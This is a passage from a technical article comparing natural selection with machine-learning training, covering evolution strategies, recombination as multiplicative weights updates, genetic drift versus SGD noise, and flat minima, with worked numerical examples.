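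Smaller perturbations would produce better offspring, and when Dailey and colleagues used a $\sigma$ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, more of the offspring beat the parent. But the parent improved much less. The number of puzzles a model solves jumps up and down with tiny changes in its parameters, which acts like random error in the scores. Suppose this error is about 0.1 in the example. With $\sigma = 0.001$, nearly a third of the offspring are truly better than the parent, but the direction of the perturbation changes their scores by only about 0.01, so the error hides its effect. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the direction changes the scores by about 0.5, which is larger than the error.

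If perturbations are too large, however, differences in curvature start to obscure the slope. In the model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, the best compromise is

$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2s^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the error and $\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)$ is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. In the example, $\sigma_*$ is about 0.038, and the average offspring is still 7 points worse than its parent. A setting that produces only inferior offspring can therefore be the best one available.

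This also helps explain why 30 offspring are enough. More offspring reduce the sideways movement, which grows with the number of parameters, but don't change the expected uphill movement. Adding offspring therefore helps little once the sideways movement does little harm. In the Sudoku runs, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 offspring. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves uphill.

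In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected step points exactly along the gradient, and the rest is noise. The offspring serve as measurements of that direction, even if none of them reaches the optimum. Dailey and colleagues call this mechanism a paradigm shift and distinguish it from gradient descent, but their own analysis suggests a smaller difference.

### What becomes of the losers

In ES, bad offspring contribute as much information as good ones. An offspring with a below-average score has a negative weight, so the update moves the parent against that offspring's perturbation, lowering any parameter that the perturbation raised. In nature, a bacterium that dies of a harmful mutation leaves no descendants, and the survivors do not acquire the opposite mutation.

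The average of a biological population can still move as ES does, because selection also depends on relative fitness and Lande's equation uses the same gradient. But ES continues from the average, which no offspring occupied, while a population continues from its surviving members. If the 30 offspring in the example were asexual organisms that had replaced their parent, the fittest would score −61.4, compared with the parent's −50, and its descendants would inherit its whole perturbation, including the sideways part. A scheme that keeps the parent unless a mutant does at least as well, such as the strict version Whitelam and colleagues analysed, would reject all 30 and stay at −50.

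The success of ES on language models is therefore evidence that very noisy gradient estimates can train them, but much weaker evidence that keeping the fittest mutants could do the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that natural evolution does not merge hundreds or thousands of individuals into one. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of survivors, but only two at a time, and each offspring receives a sample of its parents' genes instead of an average.

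## Sexual recombination as a multiplicative weights algorithm

Sexual reproduction repeatedly combines an allele with different alleles of other genes, so its success depends on how well it does across many combinations. In 2014, Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani argued that selection under sexual reproduction follows the multiplicative weights algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several options to favor.

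### Learning which expert to follow

Suppose someone follows the advice of one of $n$ financial experts each day. Expert $i$'s advice brings a gain $g_i$ between −1 and 1, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm picks expert $i$ with probability $x_i$ and then updates the probabilities:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1+\varepsilon g_i}{1+\varepsilon\bar g}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_i x_ig_i.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ sets how fast the algorithm changes the experts' probabilities. If two experts each start at 50 percent, one gains 1, the other loses 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the new probabilities are 55 and 45 percent.

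Chastain (2017), in *The Multiplicative Weight Updates Method for Evolutionary Biology*, gives a bound on the algorithm's regret, the amount by which its expected total gain falls short of the best expert's. Over $T$ days with $n$ experts, regret is at most $\varepsilon T + (\ln n)/\varepsilon$, even if an adversary chooses the gains. With ten experts, 1,000 days and $\varepsilon = 0.048$, regret is at most 96, or less than 0.1 per day.

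If $1+\varepsilon g_i$ is the fitness, the update is the same as the selection step. An asexual population therefore runs the algorithm with whole genotypes as the experts. The 2014 result concerns sexual populations, in which recombination breaks up genotypes.

### From genotypes to alleles

Consider an infinite, randomly mating population whose members carry one copy of each gene. Gene A has alleles $a_i$ with frequencies $x_i$, and gene B has alleles $b_j$ with frequencies $y_j$. The genotype $a_ib_j$ has fitness $w_{ij} = 1+s\Delta_{ij}$, where $\Delta_{ij}$ lies between −1 and 1 and $s$ is the strength of selection.

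If the two genes are statistically independent, a carrier of $a_i$ has partner $b_j$ with probability $y_j$. The average fitness of $a_i$ is then $1+su_i$, where $u_i = \sum_j y_j\Delta_{ij}$. Selection multiplies the allele's frequency by its relative fitness, and recombination reshuffles alleles without changing how common they are. Therefore

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1+su_i}{1+s\bar u}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_i x_iu_i.$$

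This is the multiplicative weights algorithm with $\varepsilon = s$, and gene B follows the same rule. Each gene corresponds to a player, its alleles to the player's options, and their frequencies to the probabilities of choosing them. Both players receive the same payoff, so game theorists call this a coordination game. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) calls an allele's average fitness across partners its mixability.

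The following fitnesses come from Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| $a_2$ | 1.000 | 1.005 |

Suppose $a_1$ and $b_1$ each have a frequency of 40 percent. The average fitness of $a_1$ is 0.4 × 1.010 + 0.6 × 1.000 = 1.004, and that of $a_2$ is 0.4 × 1.000 + 0.6 × 1.005 = 1.003. Both $a_1$ and $b_1$ spread, and the spread of $b_1$ further raises the average fitness of $a_1$. Eventually the whole population is $a_1b_1$. If both alleles instead start at 32 percent, just below the threshold of one third, the averages are 1.0032 and 1.0034, and the population ends up as $a_2b_2$, the less fit of the two matched pairs.

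### Why selection must be weak compared with recombination

The derivation assumes that the two genes are independent, but selection makes them correlated. In the example, matched pairs leave more offspring, so $a_1$ soon occurs with $b_1$ more often than it would by chance. The excess, $D = p_{11}-x_1y_1$, where $p_{11}$ is the frequency of $a_1b_1$, is called linkage disequilibrium. Each generation, selection adds to $D$ in proportion to $s$, and recombination removes a fraction $r$ of it, where $r$, the recombination rate, is 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes and close to zero for near neighbours. $D$ therefore stays small only if $s$ is much smaller than $r$.

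The geneticist Thomas Nagylaki made this precise in 1993. As Chastain presents the theorem, $D$ falls to the order of $s$ after about $\ln s/\ln(1-r)$ generations, and the population then stays close to one with independent genes. For $s = 0.01$, that takes about 7 generations if $r$ is 0.5 but 4,600 if $r$ is 0.001. An allele with a 1 percent advantage needs only about 440 generations to go from 10 to 90 percent, so when linkage is that tight, selection may be over before the theorem applies.

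Meir and Parkes show that without recombination, alleles can become correlated even under weak selection. Suppose one of four genotypes has a fitness of $1+s$, the other three have a fitness of 1, and all four start out equally common. The fittest genotype at some point makes up 62.5 percent of the population, and the others 12.5 percent each. Its two alleles then each have a frequency of 75 percent, so if they were independent, the genotype would make up only 56 percent of the population. Weaker selection delays this gap but does not shrink it.

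Their second case uses the table above, with $a_1$ and $b_1$ starting at 32 percent. If $r$ is 0.05, $D$ builds up to about 0.014. Carriers of $a_1$ then also carry $b_1$ about 36 percent of the time, which raises the average fitness of $a_1$ to 1.0036, compared with 1.0035 for $a_2$. The population ends up as $a_1b_1$, whereas two independent players would end at $a_2b_2$. With $r = 0.5$, $D$ is only about 0.001, which is too small to change the outcome.

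Chastain replies that such examples fall outside Nagylaki's conditions, which include a minimum waiting time and recombination before selection in each generation. These conditions exclude the example without recombination. The order of recombination and selection does not explain the second example, because Meir and Parkes get the same outcome either way. But that population starts close to the dividing line, where Nagylaki had warned that small deviations can change the final state. The examples are therefore consistent with his theorem, but they contradict the 2012 paper's claim that the two processes are "precisely" the same.

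Meir and Parkes also offer an exact version, which scores an allele with the partners it actually has:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i}{\bar w}\sum_j P(b_j\mid a_i)\,w_{ij}.$$

If selection comes before recombination, this holds exactly for any strength of selection and any recombination rate, because it only counts the offspring of the allele's carriers. But the allele frequencies do not determine the probabilities $P(b_j\mid a_i)$, so, as Meir and Parkes acknowledge, the players' updates alone are not enough to predict the generation after next. Their version is therefore closer to an accounting identity than to a rule of change that evolution and the algorithm share. The 2014 version is such a rule for the allele frequencies, but it is only approximately correct.

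### An allele's score as a slope of mean fitness

With independent genes, mean fitness is $\bar w = \sum_{i,j}x_iy_jw_{ij}$. Its partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $\sum_j y_jw_{ij}$, which is the average fitness of allele $a_i$ across genetic backgrounds.

For a gene with two alleles, let $p$ be the frequency of the first and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their average fitnesses. Then $\bar w = pw_1+(1-p)w_2$, whose slope is $w_1-w_2$, and the selection step gives

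$$\Delta p = \frac{pw_1}{\bar w}-p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1-w_2)}{\bar w} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\ln\bar w}{dp}.$$

This is Wright's formula. In the example, when $a_1$ has a frequency of 40 percent, it gains 0.24 × 0.001 / 1.0034, or about 0.00024, per generation. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a trait that equals 1 in carriers of the allele and 0 in everyone else, so it corresponds to $G$ in Lande's equation. In lecture notes, Barton (2016) extends the formula to several genes, if the genes are independent and fitnesses are constant. Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, prove that in continuous time such a population climbs the gradient of mean fitness, with Shahshahani's metric applied to each gene separately, until it reaches a local peak.

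All the genes change at once, which in gradient descent can make a step overshoot. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, show that the multiplicative update avoids this problem. By the Baum-Eagon inequality, mean fitness never falls, however strong selection is, as long as the genes stay independent. To show why this is surprising, they describe a couple who want to meet at either the concert hall or the beach. If they start in different places and each always goes where the other was last time, they swap places forever. If they instead use multiplicative weights, shifting the probability of each choice in proportion to its payoff, they end up in the same place.

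The earlier example in which one round of mating lowered mean fitness from 1 to 0.875 does not contradict this, because its two genes started out perfectly correlated.

When genes are linked, $D$ acts as a covariance in $G$. An allele with no effect of its own can then spread because a neighbouring allele is beneficial, which biologists call hitchhiking. Suppose a mutation with a 1 percent advantage arises in a population of a million, on a chromosome that carries a neutral allele at 10 percent frequency. By Barton's formula, if the mutation spreads, the neutral allele rises to about 88 percent when the recombination rate between them is 0.0001 and to about 33 percent when it is 0.001. At a rate of 0.01, its frequency hardly changes. With tight linkage, an allele's average fitness can thus reflect its neighbours' effects more than its own. Neher and Shraiman (2011) review the regime in which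 genes are nearly independent and how it breaks down, so that one must track genotypes instead of alleles.

### Entropy and the persistence of variation

The algorithm also has an objective. Let $U_i$ be the total payoff of allele $i$ over all generations so far. The allele frequencies approximately maximize

$$\sum_i x_iU_i - \frac1s\sum_i x_i\ln x_i.$$

The second term is the entropy of the frequencies, multiplied by $1/s$. Entropy is highest when all alleles are equally common. The sum of the two terms is largest when the frequencies are proportional to $e^{sU_i}$. Another generation multiplies each of these by $e^{su_i}$, which is close to $1+su_i$ when $s$ is small, and dividing by the total gives the update. Chastain and his co-authors suggested in 2014 that the balance between the two terms might help explain how populations keep their genetic variation, since weaker selection gives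 entropy more weight.

This overinterprets the formula, which assumes that all the alleles start out equally common. If they do not, the second term has to measure closeness to the starting frequencies instead of entropy. For example, two equally fit alleles at 90 and 10 percent stay at those frequencies, although equal shares would have more entropy. The term thus describes how slowly selection moves a population rather than a pull towards diversity. Its influence also shrinks over time, because the differences in total payoff keep growing while entropy cannot. With $s = 0.01$ and a constant payoff difference of 1, two alleles that started out equally common differ in frequency by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 generations.

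Another argument for diversity in the 2012 paper is that a two-gene population with random fitnesses has many equilibria at which several alleles coexist. For 20 alleles per gene, the paper's formula gives an expected number of at least 2,048 equilibria with five alleles at each gene. But in a commentary on the 2014 paper, the biologists Nick Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão pointed out that most geneticists believe selection cannot maintain variation in organisms with one copy of each gene. The three biologists knew of no formal proof of this.

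In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) showed that, for two independent genes, all but a negligible set of starting points lead to a single allele at each gene if no two fitnesses in the same row or column of the table are equal. They compare the mixed equilibria to a coin standing on its edge. The equilibrium at one third in the example is of this kind, since any small disturbance sends the population towards one of the matched pairs.

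Chastain accepts that the diverse equilibria are mostly unstable and emphasizes the period before a population settles. In species with two copies of each gene, selection can maintain variation if individuals with two different alleles are the fittest, but that explanation does not involve entropy.

### What the learning guarantee adds

Population geneticists already knew much of the 2014 result, including the update, its connection to mean fitness and the conditions for near-independence. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) summarizes a commentary in which Barton and his colleagues treat the algorithm as one of several equivalent descriptions of selection. In the same way, physicists can describe the same motion with Newton's laws or the principle of least action.

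The main addition is a bound on regret. For selection followed by recombination, Meir and Parkes prove that average fitness over $T$ generations is at least the average fitness of any one of a gene's $n$ alleles, minus $s^2+(\ln n)/T$. However, each allele's fitness is measured only in the genetic backgrounds that occurred. In a population that has settled on $a_2b_2$, everyone has a fitness of 1.005, while $a_1$ would have 1.000 in that background. The regret for gene A is therefore zero, even though $a_1b_1$ would have a fitness of 1.010.

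Meir and Parkes conclude that the bound guarantees nothing about fitness beyond what follows from reaching an equilibrium, which may be the worst local peak. They also simulated populations with eight alleles at one gene and five at the other, using random fitnesses. Most populations did not end up with the best genotype.

The bound is more useful when fitnesses keep changing. Suppose a genotype starts at 1 percent of an asexual population. The population always includes that genotype's descendants, so the logarithm of the population's total growth never falls more than $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, behind the genotype's own, however the environment changes. Averaged over many generations, this gap is negligible. For sexual populations, the corresponding comparison is weaker because it is with single alleles rather than whole genotypes.

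This correspondence does not explain why sex is so common, because asexual populations run the algorithm too. Papadimitriou joked in *When genes play games* (2014) that it was tempting to say "the role of sex is to enable this algorithm", but Chastain concedes that his version of the bound also holds without recombination. An advantage for sex has to come from something else, such as finite population size. Twenty genes with two alleles each have 40 alleles but over a million possible genotypes. Recombination can assemble genotypes that a finite population lacks from alleles it already has, which selection alone cannot do.

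### Dropout and model merging

Gradient training has no built-in recombination, but two techniques resemble parts of it. One is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each training step, so a unit cannot depend on particular other units. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who developed the method, cited Livnat's earlier work on sex and mixability as a motivation.

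Take the loss $(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $a+b = 1$, including at $a = 10$ and $b = -9$. Suppose that dropout removes each parameter half the time and doubles it otherwise. The average loss becomes

$$(a+b-1)^2+a^2+b^2.$$

At (10, −9) this averaged loss is 181, because the error is large when only one parameter is dropped. The minimum is now at $a = b = 1/3$. In a population with independent genes, mean fitness is likewise an average over random combinations, and it penalizes alleles that work only with rare partners. But dropout removes partners instead of replacing them with alternatives, and it trains one parameter vector by the ordinary gradient of the averaged loss. Dropout therefore resembles the way sex tests alleles, but not the inheritance of genes from two parents.

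Like sexual recombination, model merging combines two parents, in this case separately trained networks. Engineers usually average the networks' parameters, but sometimes they take some from each. The main difficulty is that hidden units with the same function can be in different positions in the two networks, whereas a gene has the same position and much the same function in both parents.

For example, let $R(x)$ equal $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute $R(x)-R(-x)$, which equals $x$. A second network with the units in the opposite order computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' parameters makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs 0. Taking the first unit from one network and the second from the other gives $2R(x)$ instead of $x$. Merging works much better when both networks are fine-tuned copies of the same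 model, because their units then usually correspond. Even then, averaging differs from recombination, because it replaces two parameter values with an intermediate one, while recombination passes on each allele intact.

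## Genetic drift compared with stochastic gradient noise

The multiplicative weights result assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, allele frequencies also change through genetic drift, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others of the same type. The noise in SGD comes from random minibatches. Physicists describe both kinds of noise with a temperature. This description is nearly exact for drift under certain conditions, but it usually fails for SGD.

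### How much a frequency drifts

The standard model of drift, named after Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, has $N$ individuals with one copy of each gene. Every generation, $N$ newcomers replace them all, and each newcomer copies a parent picked at random. If an allele has frequency $x$ and no effect on fitness, each newcomer carries it with probability $x$. As in Wright's formula, counting carriers as 1 and non-carriers as 0 gives a variance of $x(1-x)$. The new frequency is the average of $N$ independent numbers of this kind, so

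$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta x) = \frac{x(1-x)}{N}.$$

An allele at 50 percent frequency typically drifts by 5 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, and by 0.5 percentage points in a population of 10,000. If carriers have a relative fitness of $1+s$, selection adds an average change of about $s\,x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the allele's frequency.

The strength of drift depends on both population size and how individuals reproduce. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) compares the Wright-Fisher model with the Moran model, in which a single individual dies and is replaced at each step. Over a generation, selection has the same effect in both models, but drift has twice the variance in the Moran model. A Moran population of $N$ therefore has an effective population size of $N/2$, the size of the Wright-Fisher population that would drift as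 much.

### The chance that a mutation takes over

Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability that an allele at frequency $x$ eventually takes over the population, which biologists call fixation. After one generation the frequency is $x+\Delta x$, and the average of $\phi(x+\Delta x)$ over all possible changes must equal $\phi(x)$. If the changes are small, this means that

$$\mathrm{E}(\Delta x)\,\phi'(x) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\Delta x)\,\phi''(x) = 0.$$

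Both the average change and the variance contain the factor $x(1-x)$, which cancels and leaves $\phi'' = -2Ns\,\phi'$. An absent allele cannot take over and a fixed one already has, so $\phi(0)=0$ and $\phi(1)=1$. A new mutation starts at $x = 1/N$, and its probability of fixation is

$$\phi = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

This is the geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula for organisms with one copy of each gene. It assumes a large population and weak selection.

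| Population size | Advantage of 0.001 | No effect | Disadvantage of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.000000000004 |

In the population of 100, the beneficial mutation is about 10 percent more likely to take over than a neutral one, while in the population of 10,000 it is 20 times as likely. Selection dominates when $2Ns$ is well above 1, and chance does when it is well below 1.

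### Population size as inverse temperature

If mutations are rare enough to spread or disappear one at a time, the population usually has a single genotype and occasionally switches to another. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out how often such a population has each genotype in the long run.

Suppose genotype B has a log fitness $s$ higher than genotype A. Dividing the probability that a B mutant takes over a population of A by the probability of the reverse gives

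$$\frac{\phi(s)}{\phi(-s)} = e^{2(N-1)s}.$$

If A mutates to B as often as B to A, the population will have genotype B for $e^{2(N-1)s}$ times as long. With an advantage of 0.001, that is 55 percent of the time for a population of 100, 88 percent for 1,000, and practically always for 10,000. For many genotypes, the long-run probability of genotype $g$ with fitness $f_g$ is

$$\pi_g = \frac1Z\,\pi^0_g\,e^{2(N-1)\ln f_g},$$

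where $\pi^0_g$ is its probability under mutation alone and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability that a physical system at temperature $T$ is in a state of energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Log fitness corresponds to negative energy and $2(N-1)$ to $1/T$, so smaller populations correspond to higher temperatures. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* (Haldane, Manhart and Morozov, 2013) derives the same form for any time-reversible model in which fixation depends only on the ratio of fitnesses. In Moran's model, the exponent is $N-1$ rather than $2(N-1)$.

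The factor $\pi^0_g$ plays the role of entropy in physics. Suppose there are 100 equally poor genotypes for every good one, and the good one's advantage is 0.001. A population of 1,000 then has the good genotype only about 7 percent of the time, because mutation leads away from it much more often than towards it. Sella and Hirsh call the combination of log fitness and entropy "free fitness", after free energy.

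They also conclude that beneficial and harmful mutations take over equally often at this steady state, because the population must leave genotype B as often as it enters it. Drift thus keeps a finite population from settling permanently on one genotype, even on a fixed fitness landscape.

The result holds only if mutations are rare and the population has a very long time to evolve. For a stretch of 10 DNA letters in a population of 1,000, Haldane and colleagues put the upper limit on the mutation rate at roughly 0.000014 per letter per generation. When they simulated much higher rates, the distribution approached the one produced by mutation alone. The number of generations needed to reach the steady state is about the inverse of the mutation rate. For yeast, they estimate 5 billion generations, or about two million years, and fitnesses would have to stay roughly constant throughout.

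*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions whether population size should count as the inverse temperature, since the probabilities depend only on the product of population size and another factor, which could vary with the environment. This is a good reason to be cautious about comparing "temperatures" across environments, but it does not affect the formula in a fixed environment. The paper's claim that the model ignores epistasis seems mistaken, because the formula assigns a fitness to each whole genotype, and Haldane and colleagues used it to find epistasis among the nucleotides of yeast binding sites.

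### The temperature of SGD

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single training examples, and $B$ the number of examples in a minibatch. The minibatch gradient averages $B$ of these gradients, so its noise has covariance $C/B$. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) emphasize in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the sampling procedure determines this matrix, so theorists cannot assume a more convenient one.

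Each step multiplies the noise by the learning rate $\eta$, so it adds a variance of $\eta^2C/B$. Halving the learning rate quarters this variance, but training then needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance. The total variance over a given distance is therefore proportional to $\eta/B$, which is why many papers treat this ratio as a temperature.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to calculate where SGD with a constant learning rate ends up. They assumed that the noise is normally distributed, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic. With one parameter and a curvature of $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise. The variance $S$ stops changing when

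$$S = (1-\eta h)^2S + \frac{\eta^2C}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S \approx \frac{\eta\,C}{2hB}.$$

The earlier model with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$ has $h = 2$ and $C = 4$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, the approximate variance of $\theta$ is 0.10. The exact variance is 0.11, which raises the model's average loss from 1 to 1.11. With many parameters, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the long-run distribution satisfies $H\Sigma+\Sigma H = (\eta/B)\,C$, where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. Mandt and colleagues proposed choosing $\eta$ and $B$ so that this distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution of the parameters given the data.

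Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if only this ratio matters. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) notes that this account fails if the learning rate is too large. It also fails with batch normalization, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

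More recent work has clarified what the temperature describes. If the learning rate alone goes to zero, the noise disappears. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) therefore lets the learning rate and the batch size go to zero together, with their ratio fixed. This limit is only a formal device, because a batch must contain at least one example. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman keep the batch size fixed and prove that SGD's path approaches noiseless gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. The deviations from that path, multiplied by $\sqrt{B/\eta}$, approach a random process that is continually pulled back near a minimum. Their theorem supports using a temperature to describe small fluctuations around a minimum, but it doesn't establish how often SGD visits distant minima.

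### Why drift has one temperature and SGD does not

In a population with several types, selection changes the type frequencies $x_i$ by $Kf$, where $f$ lists the types' log fitnesses and the matrix $K$ has $x_i(1-x_i)$ on its diagonal and $-x_ix_j$ elsewhere. Drift adds noise with covariance $K/N$. For continuous traits, the response to selection is $G\,\nabla\ln\bar W$ and the covariance of drift is $G/N$. A population therefore drifts most in the directions in which it responds most to selection. Grimmer uses this link to derive training algorithms. Because the factor $1/N$ is the same in every direction, a single temperature describes the strength of drift relative to selection.

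This also partly answers Vanchurin's question about which power of the noise covariance gives the metric. In his framework, $G$ multiplies both the fitness gradient and its noise. Drift has covariance $G/N$, so the gradient noise that produces it must have covariance $G^{-1}/N$, which is the metric divided by $N$. Drift alone therefore gives a power of 1, the natural-gradient case. Fluctuating environments add other noise, whose covariance has not been measured.

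Plain SGD uses the same learning rate in every direction, but its noise is larger in some directions than in others. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) reports a 2018 result by Chaudhari and Soatto that SGD's long-run distribution is a Boltzmann distribution in the training loss if and only if the noise is equal in all directions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also limits the Boltzmann description to special cases such as equal noise in all directions.

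For example, suppose two training examples have the losses $(x-1)^2+y^2$ and $(x-3)^2+y^2$. The average loss is equally curved in $x$ and $y$, so a Boltzmann distribution would have the same variance in both. But the two examples' gradients differ only in the $x$ direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, the variance of $x$ settles at about 0.11, while $y$ shrinks towards 0 by 20 percent per step. The earlier case in which SGD moves two parameters in lockstep has the same cause.

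| | Genetic drift | SGD noise |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chance differences in number of offspring | Differences between examples' gradients |
| Variance per step | $K/N$ for frequencies, $G/N$ for traits | $\eta^2C/B$ |
| Directions | The same matrix as the response to selection | Usually unrelated to the learning rate, which is the same in all directions |
| Disappears when | The population has no variation left | All examples have the same gradient |
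| Long-run distribution | Boltzmann in log fitness, if mutation is rare and reversible | Boltzmann in the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions |

Genetic drift and SGD noise also disappear under very different conditions. A population without genetic variation stops drifting, however unfit it is, until a new mutation arises. SGD's noise disappears at a minimum if every example's gradient is zero there, as happens when a large network fits all its training data exactly. Two minima can have the same average loss and curvature even when every example's gradient is zero at the first and the second has nonzero gradients that cancel out. SGD can settle at the first but keeps moving around the second and may eventually leave it, whereas a Boltzmann distribution in the loss would give both about the same probability.

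Gradient noise can cancel the effect of curvature on the long-run variance. If a model's assumptions about its data are exactly right and its loss is the negative log likelihood, then, as Zantedeschi and Muthuraman note, the noise covariance $C$ equals the Hessian $H$ at the optimum. The long-run variance is then $\eta/(2B)$ in every direction, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. Natural gradient descent would make the noise covariance equal to the preconditioner, as it is in drift. It multiplies the gradient by the preconditioner $H^{-1}$, which changes the noise covariance to $H^{-1}HH^{-1} = H^{-1}$.

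### Survival of the flattest and flat minima

When mutation rates are high, a fast-reproducing type can lose to a slower one that tolerates mutations better. Claus Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after observing it in self-replicating computer programs.

Suppose a "sharp" type has 1.5 offspring on average and every mutation is fatal. A "flat" type has 1.0, but only one-fifth of its mutations are fatal and the rest have no effect. If offspring have $U$ new mutations on average, the sharp type leaves $1.5\,e^{-U}$ viable offspring and the flat type leaves $e^{-0.2U}$. At $U = 0.1$, the sharp type leaves more (1.36 compared with 0.98). At $U = 1$, the flat type does (0.82 compared with 0.55). The two are equal at a $U$ of about 0.5.

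This calculation assumes an infinite population, so survival of the flattest does not need drift. Sella and Hirsh's formula excludes this effect because it assumes that mutations are rare. In their model, a small population spends more time in broad regions of the landscape for a different reason, which is that those regions contain more genotypes.

SGD would have the same kind of bias if its noise were equal in all directions. In a Boltzmann distribution at low temperature, two minima with the same loss have weights proportional to $h^{-1/2}$ for each parameter, where $h$ is the curvature. With one parameter, a minimum with a curvature of 2 would be about 3 times as likely as one with a curvature of 20. With ten parameters, each with those curvatures, it would be 100,000 times as likely. The biological counterpart of this bias is the entropy term in small populations, not survival of the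 flattest.

The closest machine-learning counterpart of survival of the flattest is an evolution strategy with large perturbations, which also favours places where mutated offspring do well on average. SGD doesn't compare perturbed copies, but its noise raises the average loss around a minimum by $hS/2 \approx \eta C/(4B)$, which does not depend directly on the curvature. Mutation load is similar, since it depends on how many mutations are harmful and not on how harmful they are. By this measure, the SGD counterpart of a mutation-tolerant type is a minimum where gradients vary little between examples. Such a minimum is also flat only if this variation and the curvature rise together, as they do when $C$ equals $H$.

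Experiments link noise to better generalization. Smith and Le cite a 2016 finding by Keskar and colleagues that smaller batches lead SGD to wider minima and usually to higher test accuracy. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) trained an image classifier for 9,725 updates at several batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each. Test accuracy fell from 94.9 percent with batches of 2,048 to 92.5 percent with batches of 16,384, although the larger batches meant processing eight times as many images. This is good evidence that noise can help, but it does not show that wider minima are the reason.

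Flatness is also hard to define for a network. A model that multiplies its input by $ab$ computes the same function at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, but the curvature of the loss $(ab-1)^2$ in the direction of $b$ is 2 at the first point and 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. Smith and Le answer it by measuring curvature relative to the range of parameter values considered plausible before training. Rescaling a parameter changes both but leaves the ratio the same. However, SGD's noise doesn't adjust in this way, and Smith and Le rely on Keskar's experiments for the claim that it favours broad minima. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) finds that several definitions of flatness, including one based on how widely SGD scatters, agree only when noise and curvature match in a special way. Flatness is easier to define in biology because real mutations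 provide a natural scale, and a type is flat if few of them harm it.

In the tests in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, flatter networks coped better with corrupted images but not with new digits. This result fits the biological idea of robustness better than the idea that flatness improves generalization. Because the tests compare the properties of flat solutions rather than the processes that lead to them, the evidence supports an analogy between survival of the flattest and SGD's preference for flat minima, but does not show that they are the same effect.

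A larger population reduces drift but not survival of the flattest, which depends on the mutation rate. In SGD, larger batches reduce the noise and any bias toward flat minima that the noise causes. Some bias toward flatness remains even with the full dataset, because gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where each step overshoots by more than the last. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with curvature above 20.

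## One fitness score per organism, one derivative per parameter

An organism's number of offspring is a single result for its whole genome, so it does not show which genes helped. A gradient contains a separate derivative for every parameter. Working out how much each gene or parameter contributed to success or failure is called credit assignment. Backpropagation does this with little computation because it uses the network's exact formula, whereas selection and evolution strategies (ES) use only scores.

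### A network with three parameters

Suppose a tiny network turns an input $x$ into the output $c(ax+b)$. With $x = 2$, $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $c = 3$, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the loss is $(3-5)^2 = 4$.

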